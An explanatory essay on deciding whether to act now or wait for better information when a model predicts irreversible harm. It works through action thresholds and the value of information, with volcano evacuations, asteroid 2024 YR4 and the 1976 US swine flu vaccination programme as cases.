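# Acting or Waiting Under Uncertain Model Predictions When Outcomes Are Irreversible

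## The argument for acting, the argument for waiting, and how to weigh them

Governments often have to decide what to do about a harm that a scientific model predicts. For example, a volcano observatory may estimate the chance of an eruption, or an epidemiologist may project how many people a new virus will infect. The model may be wrong, and the measure that would prevent the harm is usually expensive. Officials can act, by taking the measure now on present knowledge, or wait, by leaving the decision open until they know more. The choice is hardest when a mistake would be irreversible, meaning that it could never be undone, or only at great expense or after a very long time. The problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results, and it comes up in disputes over evacuations, vaccines, dams, pollution and new technologies.

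Protective actions and interventions are easy to confuse in these disputes. A protective action, such as an evacuation or a cut in emissions, is a costly measure meant to prevent a predicted harm. An intervention, such as damming a river or adding a gas to the air, is a change people make to a system they do not fully understand.

### The argument for acting

The argument for acting runs as follows:

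1. Anyone who makes a decision about the future makes it with incomplete knowledge.
2. Waiting is also a decision, and it has consequences of its own.
3. If incomplete knowledge were enough to rule out acting, it would be enough to rule out waiting too.

Therefore uncertainty alone cannot justify inaction.

Austin Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, gave a well-known version of the argument for acting in a 1965 lecture that Rosner (2015) quotes. Hill argued that all scientific work is incomplete and later findings may overturn any of it, but that this leaves nobody free "to postpone the action that it appears to demand". Smith and Stern (2011) write in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy* that "a lack of certainty provides no rational argument against action", and that large uncertainty does not mean small risk. Someone who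 wants to do nothing has to offer evidence that the risk is small. Doubt about the model is not such evidence, because a faulty model can understate a danger as easily as overstate it.

Scientists may also take longer to settle on a model than the decision allows. Isaac (2013), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, imagines a statistician and a biologist who model the spread of cane toads, an invasive species, across Australia. The statistician's model extrapolates from past movements and can reproduce the historical record. The biologist's model is based on the toad's physiology (how far it leaps, how long it is active each day) and captures the likely mechanism, but it fails to reproduce the record. The two models make different predictions about whether the toads will reach Perth. Years of observation would show which model is better, but a government setting this year's budget for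 culling toads cannot wait that long.

This argument removes an objection to acting but does not give a reason to act. Its premises are true whether the danger is one in a million or nearly certain, so they cannot show that anyone should evacuate a city.

### Two arguments for caution

One argument for caution is "do not intervene in what you do not understand":

1. Complex systems often respond to interventions in ways that models miss.
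2. Some of those responses could be severe and irreversible.

Therefore people should leave such a system alone until they have strong evidence that the intervention is safe.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to prevent serious harm. Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defend a strict version in a 2014 paper (abstract reproduced in Curry 2015). They argue that if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment on a global scale, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

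Another argument for restraint is mathematical and does not depend on catastrophe. Isaac traces it to the economist Milton Friedman, who asked in 1953 whether a government can steady an economy by counteracting its fluctuations. Let u be the standard deviation (the typical size) of the economy's natural fluctuations, q the standard deviation of the effects of policy, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of national income is then u² + q² + 2ruq, compared with u² if the government does nothing. Policy reduces the variance only if r is below −q/(2u). When the effects of policy are as large as the natural fluctuations, r has to be below −0.5, so a government that achieves only −0.3 makes the economy less stable even though its policy pushes in the right direction on the whole.

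A government can still have reason to act when it is unsure how strongly its policy works. In 1967 the economist William Brainard worked out the best policy for this case. Suppose that one unit of policy has an average effect a, with standard deviation s, and that this effect is unrelated to other disturbances. The best amount of policy is then a²/(a² + s²) of the amount expected to hit the target. If s is half of a, that is 80%. In this model, greater uncertainty about an intervention's effect calls for a smaller intervention, and the best amount falls to zero only in the limit of complete uncertainty.

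A more basic difficulty is that "do not intervene" can be a reason for or against the same policy, depending on what counts as the intervention. Someone who sees the economy as the poorly understood system will regard a large cut in greenhouse gas emissions as the intervention and oppose it, while someone who sees the atmosphere that way will regard the emissions as the intervention and support the cut. Norman, Read and colleagues (2015), in *Climate models and precautionary measures*, ask what the correct policy would be "if we had no reliable models". For a person who takes the atmospheric view, distrust of climate models strengthens the case for cutting emissions. The maxim is therefore of little use until both sides agree on what leaving the system alone would mean, and that is often what they disagree about.

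Isaac also objects that flat bans hide the source of a disagreement. More data could settle a dispute over how probable the harm is, but it will not help much if people differ over how bad the harm would be or how much risk they can tolerate.

The other argument for caution is "wait, because you will know more later":

1. Knowledge about the danger will improve.
2. Better knowledge will allow a better choice of measure, including the choice of none.
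3. The improvement is worth more than the delay costs.

Therefore it is better to wait.

The economist David Friedman, in his online essay *Climate*, defends this argument against the common reply that one should average the possible costs of a danger, weighted by their probabilities, and then act as if that average were certain. Friedman objects that the question is what to do now. He grants that waiting makes the problem more expensive to deal with, but argues that it also brings information, so "uncertainty that will be reduced over time is an argument against immediate action".

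Friedman argues for delaying only some measures. If governments are confident that a ton of carbon dioxide does at least five dollars of damage, he writes, any measure that avoids a ton for less than five dollars is worth taking now, and only the more expensive ones should wait. He also compares the problem to wartime ammunition testing. Suppose inspectors fire 10,000 rounds from a batch and reject the batch if more than 50 are duds. If the first 51 rounds are duds, the remaining tests are pointless. Inspectors do better with a stopping rule, asking after every round whether they already know enough to decide. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory, now known as sequential analysis. Applied to policy, it means that a plan to wait should include a rule for when to stop waiting.

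Friedman's position seems closer to Smith and Stern's than their conclusions suggest. Smith and Stern deny that uncertainty justifies inaction, while Friedman's reason for waiting is that the uncertainty will shrink. His argument gives no reason to wait on a danger that nobody will learn more about for fifty years, however uncertain it is. Smith and Stern want scientists to estimate when better answers will arrive and what a delay would risk, and Friedman needs the same estimates. The real dispute is over the third premise, since Friedman thinks there is usually time to think first. The rest of the comparison is largely arithmetic, but this premise has to be checked for each danger, even if it is true of many.

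### The action threshold

Leave learning aside for a moment, and suppose that the only options are to protect people now or not to protect them at all. Protection costs C. Without it, the harm arrives with probability p and causes a loss L that protection would have prevented. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × L, the average loss over many situations of the same kind. Acting is cheaper on average when

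p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, and it can be far below one half. If protection costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, a 2% chance of harm justifies it.

*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applies this rule to evacuating the area around Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. It builds on *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008), which framed the question in terms of E, the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation. R is the average economic loss per evacuee, and V is the amount the authorities are willing to spend to save one life. The number of evacuees appears in both the cost and the loss, so it cancels out, and the threshold is R/(E × V).

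The inputs for Vesuvius are rough but instructive:

- **V, about €800,000.** An Italian programme offered families €30,000 to move out of the zone nearest the volcano, or about €8,600 per person. A long-term resident of that zone has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies a value of about €860,000 per life saved, which Marzocchi and Woo round down.
- **R, about €8,000.** This is three months of economic output per person, for an evacuation lasting three months.
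- **E, about 10%.** In simulations, a single pyroclastic flow (an avalanche of hot gas and rock) covers 10% to 20% of the surrounding area.

The threshold is 8,000/(0.1 × 800,000), or 10%, so on these numbers the authorities should evacuate even when the odds are nine to one against the feared eruption. Marzocchi and Woo suspect that many volcanologists would want more confidence before calling for an evacuation, because a false alarm would damage their reputations. But waiting for more confidence puts residents' lives at risk, which is a greater harm.

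The threshold varies a good deal with its inputs. Woo (2018), in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, applies it to Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed at least 58 hikers in September 2014. Woo values a hiker's lost outing at about $100 and a life at $10 million, and puts the chance that an eruption would kill a given hiker that day at 1 in 25. Closing the crater for a day is then justified once the probability of an eruption that day reaches 1 in 4,000, or about 2.3% over three months. Keeping hikers off a summit is much cheaper than evacuating the towns below it, so officials should do it at much lower odds. Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, tested the approach on simulated volcanic unrest beneath Auckland, using four thresholds based on two evacuation lengths and two values of life. It produced suitable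 evacuation areas, but they thought it needed more work before use in a real crisis.

### Guadeloupe in 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz in 1985

Two volcanic crises show the two ways such a decision can turn out badly. La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to produce unusual numbers of earthquakes in July 1975 and had a steam-driven explosion on 8 July 1976. Experts disagreed publicly about whether fresh magma was rising behind it, which could have led to an eruption like the one that destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre on nearby Martinique in 1902. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports that on 10 August the volcanologist John Tomblin put the probability that magma was present at 0.25, and the probability of a large eruption if it was present at 0.5. Together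 these give a 12.5% probability of a large magmatic eruption.

Scientists then reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that new magma was close to the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered 73,600 people to leave within a day. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions in all but no large eruption, and nobody died. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in about 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes lasting distrust of scientists and lasting damage to the economy of Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital. Some islanders still consider the evacuation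 unnecessary.

The fact that the evacuation turned out to be unnecessary does not settle whether it was a mistake. If one evacuee in ten would have died in an eruption without the order, as in the Vesuvius calculation, then at Tomblin's probability of 12.5% the evacuation would have saved about 920 lives in expectation, at a cost of roughly $370,000 each in 1976 dollars. Hincks and colleagues arrive at a higher probability. They asked seven volcanologists to estimate how strongly each type of evidence available in 1976 pointed to an eruption, and combined the answers in a network of linked probabilities. For 31 August 1976, this gave a probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption and 0.5 for no eruption. At 0.4, the cost falls to about $116,000 per expected life saved. The 0.4 deserves only moderate weight, because the volcanologists knew the outcome and conceded that they could not fully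 set that knowledge aside. Nobody in August could have known how many months the evacuation would last, either. Even so, the decision looks defensible on both estimates. The prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000 does not look defensible, but the case for evacuating did not depend on it.

At Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, officials made the opposite mistake and waited too long. Climbers began reporting earthquakes and plumes of gas in December 1984. The National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* describes the warnings officials received over the following year. Colombia's geological institute noted that earthquakes of the type recorded in August 1985 had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time. In October it reported a 100% chance of catastrophic lahars, which are mudflows of meltwater and volcanic debris, if Ruiz erupted. Its hazard maps showed the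 town of Armero completely buried. Members of Congress and local officials worried that such warnings would cause panic, and the government was unwilling to accept the economic and political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Ruiz erupted on the evening of 13 November, and the lahars killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero.

The 25% probability came without a date, so comparing it with the threshold does not settle whether Colombia should have evacuated Armero in October. A one-night evacuation is cheap, but one of unknown length could have cost as much per person as the evacuation on Guadeloupe. It was reasonable to plan to wait for clearer signs and then move people quickly, provided that they could move quickly. The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) suggests that they could have. Local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters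 to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. But the town had no working system for passing on a warning. Some officials expected only ash or a minor flood, and the mayor reportedly thought the mud would move slowly enough to leave plenty of time. A meeting to improve the emergency plan was scheduled for 15 November, two days after the eruption.

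People tend to judge decisions like these by their results, which is unfair. Woo's 2018 paper discusses this habit as outcome bias. If officials evacuate whenever the probability reaches a threshold of 10%, and the probabilities are accurate, nine out of ten evacuations ordered at exactly 10% will be false alarms, so a single false alarm is weak evidence that anyone decided badly. When Ruiz erupted again four years after the disaster, the authorities evacuated people and nobody died, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*.

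### What waiting is worth

The threshold compares acting now with never acting. Officials at Ruiz also had the option of waiting for better information before deciding. A numerical example shows when that option is best.

Suppose that protection costs C = 10, that the harm would cause a loss of L = 1,000, and that its probability is p = 3%. The action threshold is 1%. Acting now costs 10, and never acting has an expected cost of 30, so acting now is better. Now suppose that perfect information will arrive before the harm can occur. Officials who wait for it pay for protection only if the harm is coming, so their expected cost is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Their lowest expected cost without the information was 10, so the information is worth 9.7.

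In general, the value of perfect information is the cost of the better uninformed choice minus the cost of the informed one:

value of information = min(C, pL) − pC.

It is highest when p is exactly at the threshold (9.9 in this example), because an uninformed decision-maker then has the least reason to prefer either option. It falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Waiting for new information helps only if it could change the decision. Suppose a new study will either raise the 3% estimate to 5% or lower it to 2%. Both figures are above the 1% threshold, so officials will protect people whatever the study finds, and they have no reason to wait for it. Someone who wants to wait for more research should be able to name a result that would change the decision.

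Delay has its own cost, because the harm may come first. Let d be the probability that the harm, if it is coming at all, strikes before the information arrives. With probability 1 − p there is no harm, and waiting costs nothing. With probability p the harm is coming. It then either catches people unprotected, at a cost of L, or leaves time to protect them, at a cost of C. The expected cost of waiting is

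p[dL + (1 − d)C].

Waiting beats acting now when this is less than C, which after rearrangement gives

d < C(1 − p) / [p(L − C)].

With the numbers above, the limit is 9.7/29.7, or about 0.33. If the harm has less than a one-in-three chance of outrunning the information, officials should wait, even though the probability of harm is three times the action threshold. The limit falls quickly as the harm becomes more likely:

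| Probability of harm (p) | Waiting beats acting now if d is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 3% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.01 |

When L is much larger than C, the limit is roughly the odds against the harm multiplied by the action threshold. Marzocchi and Woo give a rule of the same form for officials who want to see the next volcano bulletin even though the probability of an eruption has already passed the evacuation threshold. Under this rule, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would strand an extra share of the population larger than O × C/L, where O is the odds that the threat will fall rather than rise by the next bulletin. With even odds and a threshold of 10%, the limit is an extra 10% of the population. Marzocchi and Woo think that around Naples, where traffic could lock up, a delay of a day or two might significantly affect how many people get out.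 The rule is rough because it treats any rise in the probability as if an eruption were then certain, and any fall as proof that an evacuation would have been wasted, although a fall from 40% to 30% would leave the probability still above the 10% threshold.

The value of d also explains much of what went wrong at Armero. The lahar took long enough to arrive that d could have been small, but without a way to warn the town, d was close to 1 and waiting was almost the same as never acting.

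The numerical example depends on several assumptions:

- Protection prevents the whole loss, and it costs the same later as it does now.
- The information is free and perfect, and it arrives all at once.
- The harm does not grow while officials wait. The only cost of delay is the chance that the harm strikes first.
- Officials want the lowest expected cost, and give no extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe.
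- Somebody knows p, d, C and L.

Real cases break all of these in some way, and three problems are especially common. The first is that the measure itself may be irreversible. In the example, acting too early wastes 10 and does no other damage, but some measures cannot be undone, and taking them gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

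Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, whereas risk has known probabilities. Smith and Stern consider it foolhardy to treat the best available probability as reliable when no expert believes it is. Isaac replies that any decision gives some weight to each outcome, so if modellers don't supply probabilities, politicians will.

The third is model error, a mistake in a model's structure that its stated error range does not reflect. Analysts can carry the uncertainty in a climate model's measured inputs through to its predictions, as Isaac notes, and still give no probability to a surprise such as an abrupt change in ocean circulation. If the 3% in the example came from a model with such a mistake, the true figure could lie well outside any error bar around it, above or below the 1% threshold.

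## Asteroid 2024 YR4: waiting for observations that arrive in time

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a simpler case than most because it largely avoids those three problems, leaving timing as the difficult part. The model is based on the physics of gravity, astronomers can attach fairly reliable probabilities to its predictions, and an unnecessary space mission would waste money but do little other lasting harm.

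### From discovery to the all-clear

ATLAS, an asteroid survey, found 2024 YR4 with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Astronomers soon saw that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They later measured it at about 60 metres across. NASA's film *Planetary Defenders* (2026) compares it with the 20-metre asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and damaged more than 7,000 buildings.

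The estimated probability of an impact rose through January 2025 and passed 1% on the 27th. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories around the world, issued its first impact warning. By then the asteroid was moving away and fading. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February, and that only larger telescopes could see the asteroid afterwards. The probability peaked at about 3% on 18 February. Over the next few days, measurements from some of the world's largest telescopes reduced it almost to zero. On 8 March, astronomers formally excluded an Earth impact, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

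When the asteroid faded from view in May 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. An impact would have mainly endangered satellites. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) estimated a chance of about 1% that the asteroid would hit a part of the Moon from which more than a tenth of the debris would reach the Earth within days. Satellites could then have received several years' or even a decade's worth of small meteoroid impacts almost at once.

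The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when no other telescope could. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) uses those images to calculate that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon, give or take 800 km.

### Why the probability rises before it collapses

Astronomers can predict where an asteroid will be years from now only to within a region, which is usually long and thin and gets smaller with each new observation. The arithmetic is simpler if we treat the region as a line on which every point is equally likely. The Earth takes up 16,400 km of this line, according to *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025). As long as the Earth is inside the region, the probability of an impact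 is 16,400 km divided by the region's length.

Now suppose that the asteroid will in fact miss the Earth's centre by 280,000 km, roughly as 2024 YR4 will, and that the region shrinks around its true position:

| Length of the region (km) | Is the Earth inside? | Probability of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3,280,000 | Yes | 0.5% |
| 1,640,000 | Yes | 1% |
| 820,000 | Yes | 2% |
| 600,000 | Yes | 2.7% |
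| 500,000 | No | 0% |

The probability peaks at just under 3%, when the Earth is at the end of the region, and then drops to zero. The asteroid's path is the same in every row. The close match with the real peak is partly luck, because real regions are denser in the middle and their centre shifts as data come in.

The probability rises across the first four rows, but the next estimate should still be 2% on average, because someone who sees only the 2% does not know where in the region the asteroid will pass. Suppose the next night's observations will remove a tenth of the region. Nine times out of ten, the Earth is in the part that remains, and the probability rises to 2.2%. One time in ten, the Earth is in the part removed, and the probability falls to zero. The common small rises and rare large falls average out to 2%, the same as the old estimate.

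The same holds for any accurate probability. If astronomers expected the estimate to rise on average, they should already have raised it. So an estimate that has climbed from 0.5% to 2% is no more alarming than one that has stood at 2% all along. Accuracy also limits how often a low estimate can become a high one. Of all asteroids whose probability reaches 20%, at least a fifth must hit. If 3 in 100 asteroids at the 3% level hit, at most 15 in 100 of them can ever reach 20%.

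The impact probability also rises early for asteroids that do hit. *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014) found in simulations that it typically climbs steadily towards one. Officials therefore cannot use an early rise to distinguish a hit from a near miss, and should go by the latest figure.

Specialists expected this behaviour. On 4 February 2025, two weeks before the peak, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory showed the warning network simulations of how the impact probability might change. In these simulations (Farnocchia 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*), the probability was likely to drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it rose above 20%. Of every 100 asteroids that reach an impact probability of 1%, about 99 should miss. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once every 5,000 years, so one should reach 1% about every 50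 years.

The probability of a Moon impact changed through the same process. Before the Webb observations, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth's centre along the line, with an uncertainty of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it crossed between 257,870 and 260,500 km. The new data moved the best estimate outwards by only 11,600 km, about half of the old uncertainty, but cut the uncertainty to 720 km, so the Moon was now far outside the range of likely crossing points. If the estimate had moved inwards by the same distance, with the same cut in uncertainty, the probability of a Moon impact would have risen to about 25%.

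### The last useful date for action

In August 2025, when the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, Barbee and colleagues worked out what a space mission could do about it. A spacecraft could deflect the asteroid with a small push or disrupt it by breaking it into small, widely scattered pieces. It could do either by ramming the asteroid or setting off a nuclear explosion.

They concluded that deflection was impractical. A ramming spacecraft would have to strike near the asteroid's closest approach to the Sun in November 2028, which required a launch by about July 2028. Its designers would also need to know the asteroid's mass, which could plausibly be from 51 million to 711 million kilograms, because a push strong enough to move a heavy asteroid might shatter a light one. There was no time to send a reconnaissance mission before building the ramming spacecraft. Nuclear deflection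 needed a launch in late 2028, which was also too soon. Disruption was still possible, with launches as late as October 2031 for a nuclear device and April 2032 for a ramming spacecraft.

Interplanetary spacecraft typically take three to five years to build. Subtracting that from the last good launch date gives the last useful date for action, after which it is too late to start:

| Mission | Last good launch | Latest start, 3-year build | Latest start, 5-year build |
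|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection by ramming | July 2028 | July 2025 | July 2023 |
| Best reconnaissance flyby | December 2028 | December 2025 | December 2023 |
| Nuclear disruption | October 2031 | October 2028 | October 2026 |
| Disruption by ramming | April 2032 | April 2029 | April 2027 |

Without Webb, the next observations would have come in June 2028, when ground-based telescopes could see the asteroid again. By then it would have been too late for deflection and for the best reconnaissance flyby. Disruption would still have been possible, but only if engineers could build the spacecraft in less than four years. Webb observed the asteroid in February 2026, early enough to start either disruption mission even on a five-year schedule. Barbee and colleagues had designed one of their sample plans, with a nuclear launch in December 2030, so that construction could potentially wait for Webb's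 result.

With a calendar like this, officials can set a separate deadline for each measure instead of asking in general whether to act or wait. They have to decide on a measure now only if its last useful date falls before the next informative observation. They lose little by postponing the other decisions. CNEOS's *Space Mission Options* (2024), a handout from NASA's asteroid centre for an exercise with an invented asteroid, presents the choice this way. It lists the launch dates for each mission and marks in red any spacecraft that engineers would have to build more than two years faster than usual.

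In the earlier formula, d is the chance that the harm arrives before the information. For this kind of danger, d also has to include the chance that the last useful date for acting passes before the information arrives, because after that date people are as unprotected as if the harm had already come. Counting only the impact itself would have made d zero, since the asteroid could not hit the Earth or the Moon before December 2032.

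By that measure, waiting in February 2025 was easy to justify. The asteroid would stay visible until about early April, so astronomers would probably know within weeks whether it would hit Earth, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), written while an Earth impact was still possible, found many launch windows. Committing to a mission when the estimated chance of impact was 3% would have gained a few weeks at most.

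### Preparing while waiting

While they waited, astronomers and engineers gathered better information and made plans that would let them act faster if an impact looked likely. This was a third option besides acting and simply waiting, since it kept a mission possible without committing anyone to it.

The Webb observations were the most valuable. Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues (2025), who asked for the telescope time, estimated in *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032* that the data had an 80% chance of pushing the probability of a lunar impact below 1%, and a 5% chance of pushing it above 30%. Either result could have changed what governments did next. The observations took a few hours of telescope time on each of two days. They also slightly raised the risk to Webb, which had to point in the direction from which micrometeoroids are most likely to damage it. The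 attempt could have failed, since Webb had never detected a near-Earth asteroid so faint.

Searching old images for an asteroid can take even fewer resources than making new observations. In December 2004, the estimated probability that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached almost 3%. The alert ended within days because astronomers found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery. *2024 YR4: Identification of Possible Precoveries in 2016 IPTF Data* (Deen and Lam, 2026) reports a similar search for 2024 YR4 in images from 2016.

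Spacecraft can be prepared in stages too. Barbee and colleagues suggest starting development with "off-ramps", points where managers could cancel or repurpose a mission if the threat disappeared. A reconnaissance craft would have been useful anyway, because the US National Academies had already recommended a practice mission to an asteroid of about this size. Diverting a spacecraft already in flight would have been much harder to reverse. NASA's Psyche could have changed course in mid-2026, and OSIRIS-APEX between September 2026 and June 2027. But Psyche would have given up the asteroid it was built to study, and OSIRIS-APEX would have given up its planned stay at Apophis. Webb's observations settled the question before anyone had to divert either spacecraft.

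In the previous section's example, protection cost 10 and the probability of harm was 3%. Suppose now that the information will come too late to use unless officials first spend 1 on preparation. If they prepare, they pay the 10 for protection only if the harm is coming, so their expected cost is 1.3, compared with 10 for protecting at once. Preparation would be worth buying at any price below 9.7, the value of the information. Real preparation is worth less, because it may not speed things up enough and the information may not settle the question.

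### If the warning had been shorter

Waiting was right for 2024 YR4 because astronomers trusted the physics, knew when they would be able to observe again, and had years to spare. Their trust in the physics mattered most to check, because a wrong model would have made the timetable misleading. Webb observations placed the asteroid only half a standard deviation from its predicted position in the sky. De Wit and colleagues also calculated that the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push from the heat an asteroid gives off, would widen the uncertainty for 2032 by only about 5%. Even so, the groups calculating the impact probability in January 2025 had to compare how they weighted the observations before they agreed on when it had passed 1%.

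Astronomers could easily have failed to get this information. De Wit and colleagues consider an asteroid on the same orbit but only about 10 metres across. Ground-based telescopes would have lost sight of it at the beginning of February 2025, while its impact probability was above 1%, and only Webb could have ruled out an impact. An asteroid of that size would do far less damage, but the example shows that knowing when the next observation will happen helps only if the object will still be bright enough to see.

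With less time before impact, officials would have had to act on weaker evidence. If the impact had been due four years after discovery instead of eight, and a 4% risk to the Earth had remained when the asteroid faded from view, they would have had to start building a spacecraft almost at once, because building one takes three to five years. There would have been a 96% chance that the mission was unnecessary. By the action threshold, it would still have been worthwhile if the impact it could prevent would cause a loss more than 25 times the mission's cost.

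If the warning is only a few months, there is no time to build a spacecraft. *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (Barbee, Benson and colleagues, 2021) describes an exercise in which the impact comes six months after discovery. Evacuation would then be the main protective action left, and the latest date to start it would depend on how long it takes to move people out.

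Waiting can make sense even with less than a day's warning, as with 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that hit the Earth in October 2008. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) shows that the first four observations, which spanned 43 minutes, gave an impact probability between 0.35% and 67%, depending on the statistical assumptions. Three more observations within the next hour raised every estimate to at least 96%. Anyone who would still have had time to respond after that hour would have done better to wait for those observations.

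## Swine flu vaccination in 1976: acting on a forecast that failed

In 1976 the United States government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a new strain of influenza that had caused one known outbreak. Officials feared a pandemic, a worldwide epidemic of a strain to which few people are immune. The virus disappeared, and they stopped vaccinating after eleven weeks because the vaccine seemed to be paralysing a small number of people. Unlike the astronomers who followed 2024 YR4, these officials could not use physics to calculate a probability and did not know when to expect an answer. But they could have the vaccine made right away, which was urgent, and decide later whether to inject it.

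### What officials knew in March 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza at the base was the Victoria strain, which was already common, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine influenza in four men, including the one who died. The Army eventually found 13 men who had been ill with it. Blood tests showed that many others had caught it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, give a figure of more than 200, while Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, say it was perhaps as many as 500. David Sencer directed the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar managed the vaccination programme there. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg,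 both at Harvard, wrote their study at the request of the next health secretary.

The virus had clearly spread from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. It also resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, including 500,000 Americans. Gaydos, Top and colleagues add in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (2006) that many experts believed pandemics came in cycles. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just argued in the *New York Times* that one arrived every eleven years, on the evidence of 1946, 1957 and 1968. This was a weak basis for a forecast, since Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

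Other evidence was less alarming. By March, health officials had looked for the virus in the towns around Fort Dix, at other Army camps and abroad, and found no other outbreak. Most of the cases at the base had been mild. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virology laboratory, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that nobody at the key advisory meeting expected a disease as deadly as the 1918 flu, and that no evidence showed whether a pandemic would occur.

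The CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met on 10 March and reviewed the findings. Neustadt and Fineberg learned from interviews that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though Kilbourne thought it very likely. The advisers did not compare these figures at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgements, not science. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability a few days later, an official replied that it was unknown.

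### How two decisions became one

Officials had about two weeks to order the vaccine. Drug companies grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the supply for the following winter. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters next, after which they could not have resumed production for several months.

They had much longer to decide about injections, since the first doses would not be ready before summer. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, an adviser and professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked how far the preparations and the disease would each have to progress before the government switched from vaccinating everyone to storing the vaccine, or back again. Harold Schmeck, who covered the meeting for the *New York Times*, told Neustadt and Fineberg that nobody answered. Alexander's concern was mainly medical. He thought doctors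 should be slow to put foreign material into people's bodies, especially those of 200 million people.

In a memo to Mathews dated 13 March, Sencer offered four options: do nothing, encourage people to get vaccinated through the usual channels, run a purely government programme, or run a programme that also used private doctors. He recommended the last, at a cost of $134 million, about $100 million of it for vaccine. He did not list the option of making the vaccine and holding it in reserve. Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

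Each official who passed on the warning made the risk sound greater. Advisers who privately thought a pandemic unlikely had agreed that it was possible. Sencer called it a "strong possibility". Mathews then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Sencer and Millar blame Mathews's staff for bringing up 1918, which they say the CDC had deliberately played down. But the second fact in Sencer's own memo was that the virus was related to the one implicated in the 1918 pandemic, and the memo then gave the number of Americans that pandemic had killed.

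President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March, among them Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. Alexander had not been invited. Ford asked whether anyone objected to going ahead, and nobody spoke. He then announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

Officials gave several reasons for settling both questions at once. Influenza makes people ill within days, but a vaccine takes about two weeks to work, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make the president decide twice. Officials also worried about blame. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine that could have saved them sat in a refrigerator.

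Reuel Stallones, another adviser, later described the committee's medical reasoning as a table with four cells: a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. In his view, avoidable harm occurred only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This reasoning overlooks any harm from vaccinating people when no pandemic comes, which is what the country ended up doing.

### What happened

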